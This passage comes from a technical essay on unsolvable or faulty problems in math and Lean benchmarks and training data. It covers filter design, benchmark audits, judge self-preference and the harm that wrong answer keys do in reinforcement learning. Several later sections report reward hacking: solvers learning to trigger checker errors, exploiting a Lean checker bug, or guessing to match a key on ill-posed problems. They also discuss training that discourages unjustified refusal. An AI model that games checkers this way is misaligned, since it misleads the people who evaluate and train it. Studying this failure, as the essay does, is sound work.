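The provers should run before the judge, even though proof attempts can cost more than a call to a judge, because a proof or disproof is certain, while a sound problem that the judge deletes never reaches the provers. Suppose a pool has 3,500 sound and 1,500 unsolvable statements, and the provers prove half of the sound ones and refute 40% of the unsolvable ones. That leaves 1,750 sound and 900 unsolvable statements for the judge. If the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly, it wrongly removes 175 sound statements and wrongly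 keeps 90 unsolvable ones, compared with 350 and 150 if it had judged the whole pool.

This gain depends on the judge making some of its errors on statements that the provers can settle. If it errs only on statements they can't settle, running the provers first only reduces the number of judge calls. The judge's error rates on the remaining statements will also be higher than its average, so a builder has to measure them on those statements.

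Some mechanical checks require a proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes one that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. The check was a response to a statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals. A reviewer had judged the statement's translation back into ordinary language to be faithful, but people who examined the proof found that two of the statement's premises could not both hold.

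The human audit comes last so that it measures the errors left by the whole process. By then, experts can skip every statement that already has a proof. Of the 3,323 theorems in D_3k, only about 1,220 lack one. If 166 of those are unsolvable, a random sample of 200 from the 1,220 would estimate that number to within about 58, compared with about 103 for a random sample of 200 from all 3,323.

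## How wrong solvability labels change benchmark scores

Unsolvable problems that a filter keeps in a test lower the highest score a solver can reach. If the filter discards solvable problems, the test over-represents the ones the judge could handle. Scores can be distorted even when every solvability label is right. A statement weaker than the original is usually provable, so the filter correctly keeps it, and solvers get credit for an easier problem.

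### Unsolvable problems lower the ceiling

If a share b of the problems is unsolvable, and a solver succeeds on a share a of the sound ones, then

score = (1 − b) × a

Even a perfect solver scores only 1 − b, which would be 95.6%, 80.2% and 98.0% in the previous section's three scenarios for D_3k.

Suppose a test presents 100 statements as theorems, but 20 are false. A prover that can prove 90% of the true statements scores 72, and one that can prove 60% scores 48, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. Their order stays the same because both scores shrink by the same factor, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance.

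The formula holds for false theorems in Lean, which nobody can prove. But a broken problem in ordinary language still has an answer key, which a solver can match by overlooking the fault. The broken AIME problem described earlier has no solution, but a solver that ignores the extra condition will answer 699, the answer to the original problem. If 699 is still the key, that solver gets the point, and one that reports the contradiction does not.

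Wrong solvability labels can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 20 of 100 problems are broken but keep their old answer keys. The first model solves 85% of the sound problems and objects to all the broken ones, so it scores 68. The second solves 75% of the sound problems but matches the old key on 15 of the broken ones, so it scores 75.

To measure the effect of false theorems directly, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults from four Lean benchmarks, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

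With 20 problems, a result of 3 is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 36%, so the difference between the two provers could be due to chance. In the rerun, DeepSeek-Prover failed on 17 of the corrected statements, just as it had failed on the false ones. A builder who saw only those failures could not have told whether the test contained the false statements or the corrected ones.

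False theorems seem to lower weak provers' scores very little, but they matter more as provers improve. In the full FormalMath benchmark, the checkers refuted 1.0% of the statements. A prover that would solve 15% of those statements after correction loses 0.15 percentage points, while a perfect prover loses 1 point.

### Discarded problems change what the test measures

Discarding sound problems doesn't change the highest possible score, but it can change how models rank. Suppose a pool has 60 algebra and 40 geometry problems, all sound, and the judge is bad at geometry. It labels 30 of the geometry problems unsolvable, roughly at random.

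| | Algebra solved | Geometry solved | Score on all 100 | Score on the 70 kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model X | 45 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 77% | 76% |
| Model Y | 51 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 71% | 80% |

Model X is better on the full pool but worse on the filtered one. Someone who has only the filtered test can't detect this reversal, because every problem left in it is sound.

If the judge discards hard problems of every kind, the ranking of solvers may stay the same, but all the scores will be too high. D_3k shows how large the uncertainty can be. Plain reinforcement learning proved 1,977 of its 3,323 theorems, or 59.5%. Those 3,323 include unsolvable theorems that GPT-5 mini kept and exclude sound ones that it removed. The table corrects for both errors, using the error rates assumed in the previous section. Its last two columns give the share of sound theorems in the original sample of 5,000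 that the solver would have proved, first if it could prove none of the wrongly removed ones and then if it could prove them all.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Sound theorems in the sample | Proves none of those removed | Proves all of those removed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 90% | 3,529 | 56% | 66% |
| 70% | 95% | 2,805 | 70% | 75% |
| 90% | 75% | 4,343 | 46% | 71% |

The first column is probably closer to the truth, because the theorems a judge mistakes for false ones tend to be hard. But the reported 59.5% is compatible with anything from 46% to 75%, depending on error rates that nobody measured.

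### Weaker statements raise scores

One exercise in ProofNet is to prove that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The usual proof takes p = 13. Since 312 = 8 × 3 × 13, the number of Sylow 13-subgroups must divide 24 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. The only such number is 1, and a Sylow 13-subgroup is normal if it is the only one. The Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print lets p be any number, so it can be proved trivially by taking p = 1 and the subgroup that contains only the identity.

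A solvability filter would rightly keep this statement, although it is unfaithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that provers had lower pass rates on the human-corrected version of ProofNet, which repairs weakened statements like this one, than on the original.

Erdős Problem 124 is the best-known case. In late 2025, Harmonic's system Aristotle proved a Lean version of this open problem without help. The Lean version was weaker than what Paul Erdős had intended, and according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

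The problem starts with several whole numbers d, called bases, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. It asks whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In the version that Aristotle proved, every base may also contribute its zeroth power, which is 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the available powers in increasing order are then

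1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Each number in this list is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones. If the earlier numbers can make every total up to their sum S, then including the next number makes every total up to S plus that number. Repeating this step along the list gives every whole number.

The same argument works for any bases that qualify. Let m be the next power in the list. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), where dᵉ is the first power of d not yet listed. Since dᵉ is at least m, that sum is at least (m − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums over all the bases gives at least m − 1, which is the required bound.

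The harder version does not allow the zeroth powers. The list for 3, 4 and 7 then starts 3, 4, 7, 9, and no combination makes 1, 2, 5 or 6, so the argument fails at the first step. Lean correctly accepted Aristotle's proof, but a benchmark containing this statement would have recorded a solved Erdős problem.

Weak statements and false ones can hide each other. Suppose 10% of a test's statements are false and another 10% are so weak that every prover succeeds on them. A prover that would solve a share a of the intended problems then scores 0.8a + 0.1:

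| Share of the intended problems solved | Score on the faulty test |
|---:|---:|
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

When a fifth of the statements in a test are faulty, the middle prover gets the same score it would get if none were. The weak prover scores higher than it should and the strong one scores lower, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. A plausible average score is therefore not evidence that a benchmark is sound.

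### The FrontierMath audit

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote for Epoch AI, a research group, with funding from OpenAI. Solvers submit a short program that returns the answer, and another program checks the answer. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, the group estimated at the original release that 7% of the problems were faulty.

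The estimate was far too low. On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review assisted by AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that the group believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced a corrected version on June 12 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems:

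| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the 147 faulty problems, 135 could be repaired and the other 12 were removed. A filter that labeled all 147 unsolvable and deleted them would have discarded more than a third of the benchmark. Removals made up 14% of the hardest tier and under 2% of the others. Deleting unfixable problems may therefore make a benchmark slightly easier, even when every deletion is justified.

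Epoch AI does not report how many faults were of each kind, so the 42% cannot be divided into unsolvable problems and solvable ones with wrong answer keys. The figure also does not imply a ceiling of 58%, because some of the corrected faults may not have affected the score. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar. The ceiling formula predicts this result when faults affect all models equally.

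Two earlier corrections show why the kind of fault matters. Epoch AI found problems with two Tier 4 items in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI only had to regrade the saved answers, and five OpenAI models gained a point. The other had an error in the problem statement. Its saved answers were useless because the models had answered a different question, so Epoch AI reran the corrected version, but only on models that had scored above 10%. This saves money but gives weaker models no chance to gain the point, which is worth about two percentage points on a test of about 50 problems.

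### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a checked version. Experts reviewed each question, answer and worked solution. Several models also made eight attempts at each question, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and listed the other 689 as uncertain.

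They then tested eight models on the questions without images, using the original and the checked versions. The table gives their main results, which cover seven of the eight. The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer had changed:

| Model | All items, before | All items, after | Repaired items, before | Repaired items, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
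| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

After the repairs, the seven models each gained 8 to 12 points across all items, and their ranking stayed the same except that one tie broke. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first. For most of the models, the gain on all items is about 26% of the gain on repaired items, so about a quarter of the questions must have had a fault that affected scoring.

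The faults affected some models' scores more than others. Repairing them shrank Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 from 15.5 points to 11.8. If the faults had only lowered the maximum possible score, repairing them would have widened the gaps between models. The two models did about equally well on the repaired items, but Gemini had matched the published answers for 19% of the faulty versions and DeepSeek for only 8%. Gemini may have been better at guessing what a badly worded question meant, or it may have seen more of the published answers, including wrong ones.

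Most of the mathematical faults were wrong answer keys. Among the mathematics items that the first stage did not accept, more than 92% had a valid question, while 37% had an invalid answer. A solvability filter can do little about a valid question with a wrong answer, because it either correctly keeps the item, leaving the error in place, or discards a question that only needed a new answer.

Two examples from other subjects show the difference between a wrong answer key and an unsolvable question. A computer science item was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the larger model accepts when both models are the same. The acceptance probability depends on the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is then exactly 1, so the larger model always accepts. The key gave "less than 1", but the question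 itself was sound. A chemistry item gave molecular masses that could not satisfy its own equation, so it had no solution until the team corrected the numbers.

Zhai and colleagues excluded an item whenever they were in doubt, reasoning that leaving out a valid item mainly reduces coverage and causes no measurement error. That is true only if the excluded items resemble the others. In the geometry example above, no faulty problems remain, but the ranking is still wrong. The 689 uncertain items are unlikely to be typical, since the team classed an item as uncertain when it called for expertise they did not have or when experts disagreed. The team published these items with the reasons for doubt, which at least lets others check them.

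### When models audit the tests that rank them

Both audits used language models to find errors in benchmarks used to rank language models. This is hard to avoid because few people can check the problems, but it can bias the result in two ways.

Suppose a model's answers match the key on 80 of 100 problems, but both are wrong on 3 of those 80. On the other 20, the key is wrong 12 times and the model 8 times. The model is right on 77 + 12 = 89 problems, so its real accuracy is 89%, while its benchmark score is 80%.

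| Audit | Model's score afterwards |
|---|---:|
| None | 80% |
| Experts settle every disagreement correctly | 92% |
| The auditor always sides with the model | 100% |

If experts review only the problems where the model and the answer key disagree, the corrected score is 3 points too high even when the experts make no mistakes, because nobody checks the problems where the model and the key are both wrong in the same way. If the auditor always sides with the model, the score is meaningless. The score rises in both cases, so a higher score after an audit is weak evidence that the corrections were right.

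Zhai and colleagues also present the models' confidence as support for their repairs. Average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording the team had corrected. Making a question clearer would raise confidence, but so would rewriting it as models suggested, and models did propose some of the repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the experts saw the models' answers.

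The auditors may also have a stake in the ranking. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, some of them on the team that makes Qwen, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking is one of the models they ranked. It was level with Claude Opus 4.5 before the audit. The paper's table of results shows it gaining 8.2 points on all items, which puts it behind Claude, but the text gives the gain as 8.9 points, which puts it ahead. The discrepancy looks like an ordinary slip, but it shows that a difference of 0.7 points can change a close ranking.

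A judge could favor its own family of models without being designed to. Models from one company may fail on the same problems, and a judge that cannot solve a problem may call it unsolvable. Suppose two solvers from different companies each solve 70 of 100 solvable problems, and each solves all 30 that the other fails. A judge related to the first solver wrongly discards 12 of the 30 problems that the first solver fails. The first solver's score rises from 70% to 80% (70 of 88), and the second's falls from 70% to 66% (58 of 88).

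Neither of these audits tests for this, and the nearest measurement concerns a different kind of fault. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used models to check multiple-choice questions from 12 benchmarks against 19 rules of good question writing, such as avoiding ambiguous wording. Removing the questions that broke at least two rules changed the ranking of the ten models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from third place to first, GPT-5 from first to second and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from second to fourth.

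Part of this shift came from using a different sample. When Balepur and colleagues kept the same number of questions at random, Gemini moved up to second and Claude down to third. The rest was larger than chance would explain. For each rule, they used whichever model agreed best with people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best agreement overall, so it probably judged several rules. Its rise could reflect a bias toward its own strengths or greater skill at well-written questions. To separate the two, researchers would need to have judges from several companies filter the same pool, then check whether each company's solvers gain most from their own judge's removals. For solvability labels, the pool should consist of problems with proofs or refutations, so that researchers can count wrong removals.

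### Disagreement among models as a sign of a bad item

Models can help find bad items without judging them directly. An item's answer key is suspect when stronger models match it less often than weaker ones do.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a score. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the properties of the questions together. In their version, the probability that a model with ability θ matches the key is

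P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models, c is the chance that a very weak model's answer matches the key, and d is the same chance for a very strong model. The value of d should be close to 1 for a good question but close to 0 if the key is wrong, because strong models find the right answer, which doesn't match the key.

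Suppose a question has four options, so c is 0.25, and a(θ − b) is 2 for a strong model. That model matches the key 91% of the time if d is 1 and 3% of the time if d is 0. Land and Bikel fit each question with both values of d and flag it if d = 0 explains the answers better.

The statistical method was applied to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items it scored highest, 95% had wrong labels. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%, so most of the information comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the statistics add a little.

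These percentages are partly circular because GPT-5.4, one of the 114 models, also decided which labels were wrong, after reading strong models' arguments on both sides. Leaving it out of the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but strong models could still share mistakes. The method also flagged 6 of 165 items in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose labels Land and Bikel assumed to be right. On these six, weaker models guessed almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same tempting wrong answer. If the labels are right, a good test should keep these questions. The five-spheres problem from an earlier section could produce the same pattern if stronger models are the ones that take the shortcut to 32.

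Only 26 of the 874 items the method flagged came from multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH, two older sets of school and competition mathematics problems, although these made up almost a third of the items it scored. Most of the other flagged items came from tests in which a model chooses the better of several responses, where labels are often a matter of taste. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on mathematical answer keys.

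Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to score other models' responses, matched 78% of the flagged labels in these preference tests, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data may have contained the same labels, or its developers may have tuned it to these benchmarks. If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, matching 78% of them rather than 38% adds two percentage points to a model's score, enough to change the order of models with close scores.

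Disagreement does not help identify unsolvable theorems, because failed proofs in Lean give the models no other answer to agree on. Land and Bikel had to drop items on which all the models gave the same answer before fitting their formula, and they examined by hand the 27 on which every model contradicted the key. Similarly, a theorem that no prover has settled must be refuted or checked by an expert before anyone can say whether it belongs in the test.

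## How wrong solvability labels affect training

In reinforcement learning with checked answers, a solver makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks each one. The checker may be Lean, or a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. Training then makes the solver more likely to produce attempts that the checker accepts, even when those attempts are wrong.

Unsolvable problems that get past a filter can therefore do two kinds of harm. A false theorem in Lean has no proof, so a sound checker rejects every attempt, and the main harm is wasted computing time. An ill-posed problem in ordinary language may still come with an answer key, and a solver can then earn a reward by making up the missing information. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between wrong answer keys, calling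 a key "inactive" if the solver never gives the answer it lists and "active" if the solver sometimes does.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many training methods, including the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compare each attempt with the solver's other attempts at the same problem. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

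Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the solver doesn't change. (In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) Some methods discard such groups and draw other problems, but only after the solver has used compute on the attempts.

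A very hard problem looks the same as an impossible one until the solver first succeeds. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how the chance p that an attempt is wrong changes during training. With a perfect checker, p falls at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^(3/2). The rate is zero at p = 1, so a solver that always fails never starts to learn. At a pass rate of 1%, a solver learns about 127 times more slowly than at 50%.

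Other parts of the reward can give failed attempts different scores. Bailey and colleagues penalized attempts that used more than 80% of the available length, with a reward that fell from 0 to −1 as an attempt neared the limit. Attempts at an impossible theorem could never earn a positive reward under this rule, but the penalty on long ones could still push the solver towards shorter proofs. The paper does not report whether that happened.

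### What impossible theorems cost in D_3k

The self-play method of Bailey and colleagues assumes that every target theorem has a proof. The solver learned only from correct proofs of theorems that it solved in at most half of its attempts. At eight attempts per round, each impossible theorem had used 1,600 attempts by round 200 without producing a proof.

Self-play can double the number of attempts wasted on an impossible theorem. For each theorem that is still unsolved, a second model, the conjecturer, writes one simpler, related theorem per round as practice, and the solver makes eight attempts at that as well. This stops only when the original theorem is solved, so an impossible theorem could lead to 200 practice problems and another 1,600 attempts by round 200. The actual number is probably somewhat lower, because at the start only about half of the conjecturer's outputs had a usable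 format.

In the three scenarios calculated earlier, D_3k contains 66, 147 or 659 impossible theorems. They would account for 2%, 4.4% or 20% of the 5.3 million attempts at target theorems by round 200. Their share of the practice problems would be larger and would grow as the solver proved other theorems. Once only about 1,220 theorems remain unsolved, the impossible ones would be the source of 5%, 12% or 54% of the practice problems.

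Some of those practice problems can still be useful. The false theorem `no_premise`, for example, could lead the conjecturer to write `positive_premise`, which is true and might help the solver learn about subtraction in Lean. The conjecturer also gets no reward for a practice problem that the solver never proves, which discourages false ones. But a third model, the guide, gives its highest relevance scores to lemmas that would make the target much easier to prove. True lemmas can never complete a proof of a false target, so the guide's scores mean little in that case.

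Practice aimed at an impossible theorem might still help the solver prove other theorems. Bailey and colleagues tested practice problems that the conjecturer wrote without seeing any target theorem. The solver could learn from many of them, but it proved no more targets than it did with plain reinforcement learning. The attempts spent on impossible theorems are easy to count, but nobody has repeated the main run without those theorems, so we don't know how many more proofs the solver would have found.

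Rules that save effort on easy theorems can increase the share of attempts wasted on impossible ones. In one of the paper's baselines, the solver stopped attempting a theorem once it had found 16 proofs, so this share grew as solvable theorems dropped out.

A strict filter can wrongly remove sound theorems. It might have discarded many of the theorems that self-play proved and plain reinforcement learning never did, and then no amount of training would have produced their proofs. If the proof checker is sound, the main harm from a lenient filter is wasted computing time, so a lenient filter may be the better choice when hard theorems are scarce.

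All of this assumes that the checker is sound. If a solver found a bug like the `apply?` one, it could "prove" false theorems, and training would reinforce exploiting the bug. There is no report that this happened with D_3k.

### When an answer key rewards a guess

An example from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) shows how an ill-posed problem can produce false rewards. In the original problem, a set of consecutive positive integers starting with 1 is written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The numbers must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7.

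Without the words "beginning with 1", the problem has several answers. One trained solver assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which works if they run from 27 to 44. If a dataset builder kept this version with the original answer key, a solver could earn a reward by assuming that the numbers begin with 1 and answering 7. If two of eight attempts in a group did this, those two would each have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six would each have −0.58, including any that correctly pointed out the missing information.

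Yang and colleagues measured the effects of the two kinds of wrong key separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced some of the keys with wrong ones. The inactive keys were text that the solver was very unlikely to produce, and the active keys were wrong answers that it had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% before training.

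| Share of keys that are wrong | Inactive keys | Active keys |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

When 90% of the keys were inactive, the solver could learn from only 80 problems but still gained more than 11 points, whereas with 90% active keys it ended up worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, the two columns differ by less than two points. Wasted attempts alone can't easily explain the drop from 44.5% to 38.7% in the inactive column, since 560 good problems remained. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between training runs.

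The difference was clearer on three tests of science and general knowledge, which were outside the training material. With half of the keys wrong, the average score was 57.2% for inactive keys and 49.1% for active ones.

Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the keys during training. They replaced a key with the solver's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had already been the most common in earlier passes. With 50% active wrong keys, this raised the mathematics score from 35.5% to 41.9%. The method suits well-posed problems with wrong keys, but on an ill-posed problem the most common answer is a guess, so the repair could make the false reward permanent.

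### The dispute over noisy data

Several studies from 2025 found that wrong rewards did little harm. Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

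Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined the answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced them, and an automatic checker had marked them wrong after comparing them with the answer keys. But 8 of the first 20 that Zhu and Kang inspected were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form.

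To clean the data, GPT-5 Pro first listed every valid answer to each problem. A symbolic checker and GPT-5 then looked for supposedly wrong answers that matched a valid one. Removing these matches cut the data by 16.4%, leaving 12,769 problems. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers had 9.0% lower accuracy than one trained on clean data on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on AMC problems, which come from another American school competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box.

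The correct answers mixed into Shao and colleagues' dataset probably don't explain the whole disagreement. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the loss grew from 1.5% with 10% wrong answers to 9.8% with 100%. If the loss grows linearly between those points, 84% wrong answers should cause a loss of about 8.3%, but Shao and colleagues reported less than 5%. Differences between the training runs may account for the rest.

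The cleaning may also have missed some correct answers. If only 16.4% of the original answers were right, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. However, Zhu and Kang checked a final sample of 100 of the GPT-5 judge's decisions by hand and found no errors. If correct answers did remain, wrong answers do more harm than they measured.

Zhu and Kang deliberately used active wrong answers, which they took from the same model that they then trained as the solver. During training, the solver received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on clean data, because it already tended to give them. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the solver is rewarded for its existing mistakes and explores fewer alternatives. When it could make several attempts at each problem, the solver solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training.

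Natural errors did similar harm in a different task, translating questions into database queries. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 exercises. Models trained on the original exercises were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected versions.

These experiments compare wrong answers with corrected ones, whereas a solvability filter deletes problems. Deleting problems might do little harm in some cases, since Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models improved almost as much from eight mathematics problems as from 2,048. Wrong answers in mathematics also did those models fairly little harm. But Llama models in mathematics, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did clearly worse once at least half the answers were wrong. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much relevant material was in each model's earlier training. All the models date from 2024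 and have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger current models may behave differently.

### Does "Rate or Fate" contradict these losses?

Rad and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe a checker by its true-positive rate, the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference is

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

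Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The difference between these rates, J, is 0.7. A right answer then earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so right answers tend to score above the group's average and become more common. In a mathematical model of this training, a checker with any positive J eventually brings the solver to the same accuracy as a perfect checker would, but more slowly. At J = 0 the solver learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, the switch between improving and getting worse also occurred near J = 0.

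Rad and colleagues' model doesn't apply directly to wrong answer keys, because it assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. On every attempt, a wrong key rejects the right answer and accepts the same wrong one. Its true-positive rate on that problem is therefore 0. If the solver sometimes gives the answer on the key, the false-positive rate is above 0 and J is negative. The formula then predicts that the solver will learn the wrong answer.

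If 20% of the keys are wrong, J is negative on those problems but can still be well above zero over the whole dataset, because the checker accepts about 80% of all right answers. The losses that Zhu and Kang found with entirely wrong keys are therefore compatible with the theory.

An ill-posed problem with an answer key has a similar effect, because the only right response is to point out the fault, and grading against the key always marks that response wrong. A false theorem in Lean differs because no attempted proof earns a reward, so training has nothing to reinforce.

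The two papers conflict if someone uses the dataset's average J to predict the effect of wrong keys. A positive average would suggest that wrong keys only delay learning, but Zhu and Kang found lower accuracy even with 10% wrong answers. They stopped training after three passes because further passes brought no improvement.

Even random errors can do more than slow training when the training budget is limited. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the Python solver in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. When J, the rate of accepting right answers minus the rate of accepting wrong ones, was 0.3, the solver scored 16.0 if most errors were rejections of right programs and 14.6 if most were acceptances of wrong ones. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed,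 although J was still 0.4.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors are hard to exploit, but a solver can learn to trigger predictable ones. In one experiment they describe, the checker also rewarded wrong answers to arithmetic problems if they contained "python", and the solver's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A solver can also learn to answer ill-posed problems as if nothing were wrong, and it may do the same with new problems if this is often rewarded.

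### Keeping unsolvable problems with the right label

A solver may stop objecting to ill-posed problems even if all of its training problems are sound. With only sound problems in the training set, "I don't know" never earns a reward, while a guess sometimes does. Shi and colleagues tested this on four models, using DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. They also trained each model on a version in which they had replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. (Liu and colleagues took their unanswerable problems for the probe experiments from the same source.)

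| Solver | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | AMC 2023 accuracy, ordinary training | AMC 2023 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 57% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 15% | 12% |

The refusal columns show how often each model answered "I don't know" to 246 unanswerable problems that people had checked. Three of the four models learned to refuse, and on MATH-500 only Llama lost any accuracy (three points). The losses on AMC 2023 were larger, but they may be partly due to chance, because that test has just 40 problems and the smallest model lost the most without learning to refuse.

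The unanswerable problems also had label errors. The model o3-mini created them by altering sound problems. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and judged about 87% of the changes successful. Some problems in the other 13% were still answerable, so training rewarded the solver for giving up on them.

Peng and colleagues designed UnsolvableRL to discourage this kind of unjustified refusal. They trained the solver on puzzles and AIME problems, some of which a model had rewritten to contain a contradiction. The solver receives 1 for a correct answer, including a correct "unsolvable", 0 for a wrong answer, and -0.5 for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. It can also answer "beyond my capabilities", which earns a small reward when its success rate on the problem is below a target and a penalty when the rate is above it.

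The penalty lowers the expected reward for calling a problem unsolvable just because it is hard. Let q be the probability that a problem is unsolvable, and s the probability that the solver answers correctly if it is solvable. The expected reward is (1 − q)s for trying to answer and q − 0.5(1 − q) for saying "unsolvable". For a hard problem with s = 10%, "unsolvable" is the better choice only when q exceeds 37.5%. Without the penalty, that threshold would be 9%.

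After training, Qwen3-4B detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. But 792 of the 899 test problems were puzzles of the same types as in training. On the AIME problems, it detected about 19 of the 47 unsolvable ones (40.4%), up from about 7 (14.8%), while its accuracy on solvable ones hardly changed (67.9% to 69.6%). The AIME result is still encouraging, since the training set included only 32 unsolvable AIME problems.

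The penalty is harmful if the training set contains no unsolvable problems. When Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on such a set, its detection rate was 68.8% without the penalty and 4.2% with it. With the penalty, answering "unsolvable" always lost the model half a point, so it mostly stopped giving that answer.

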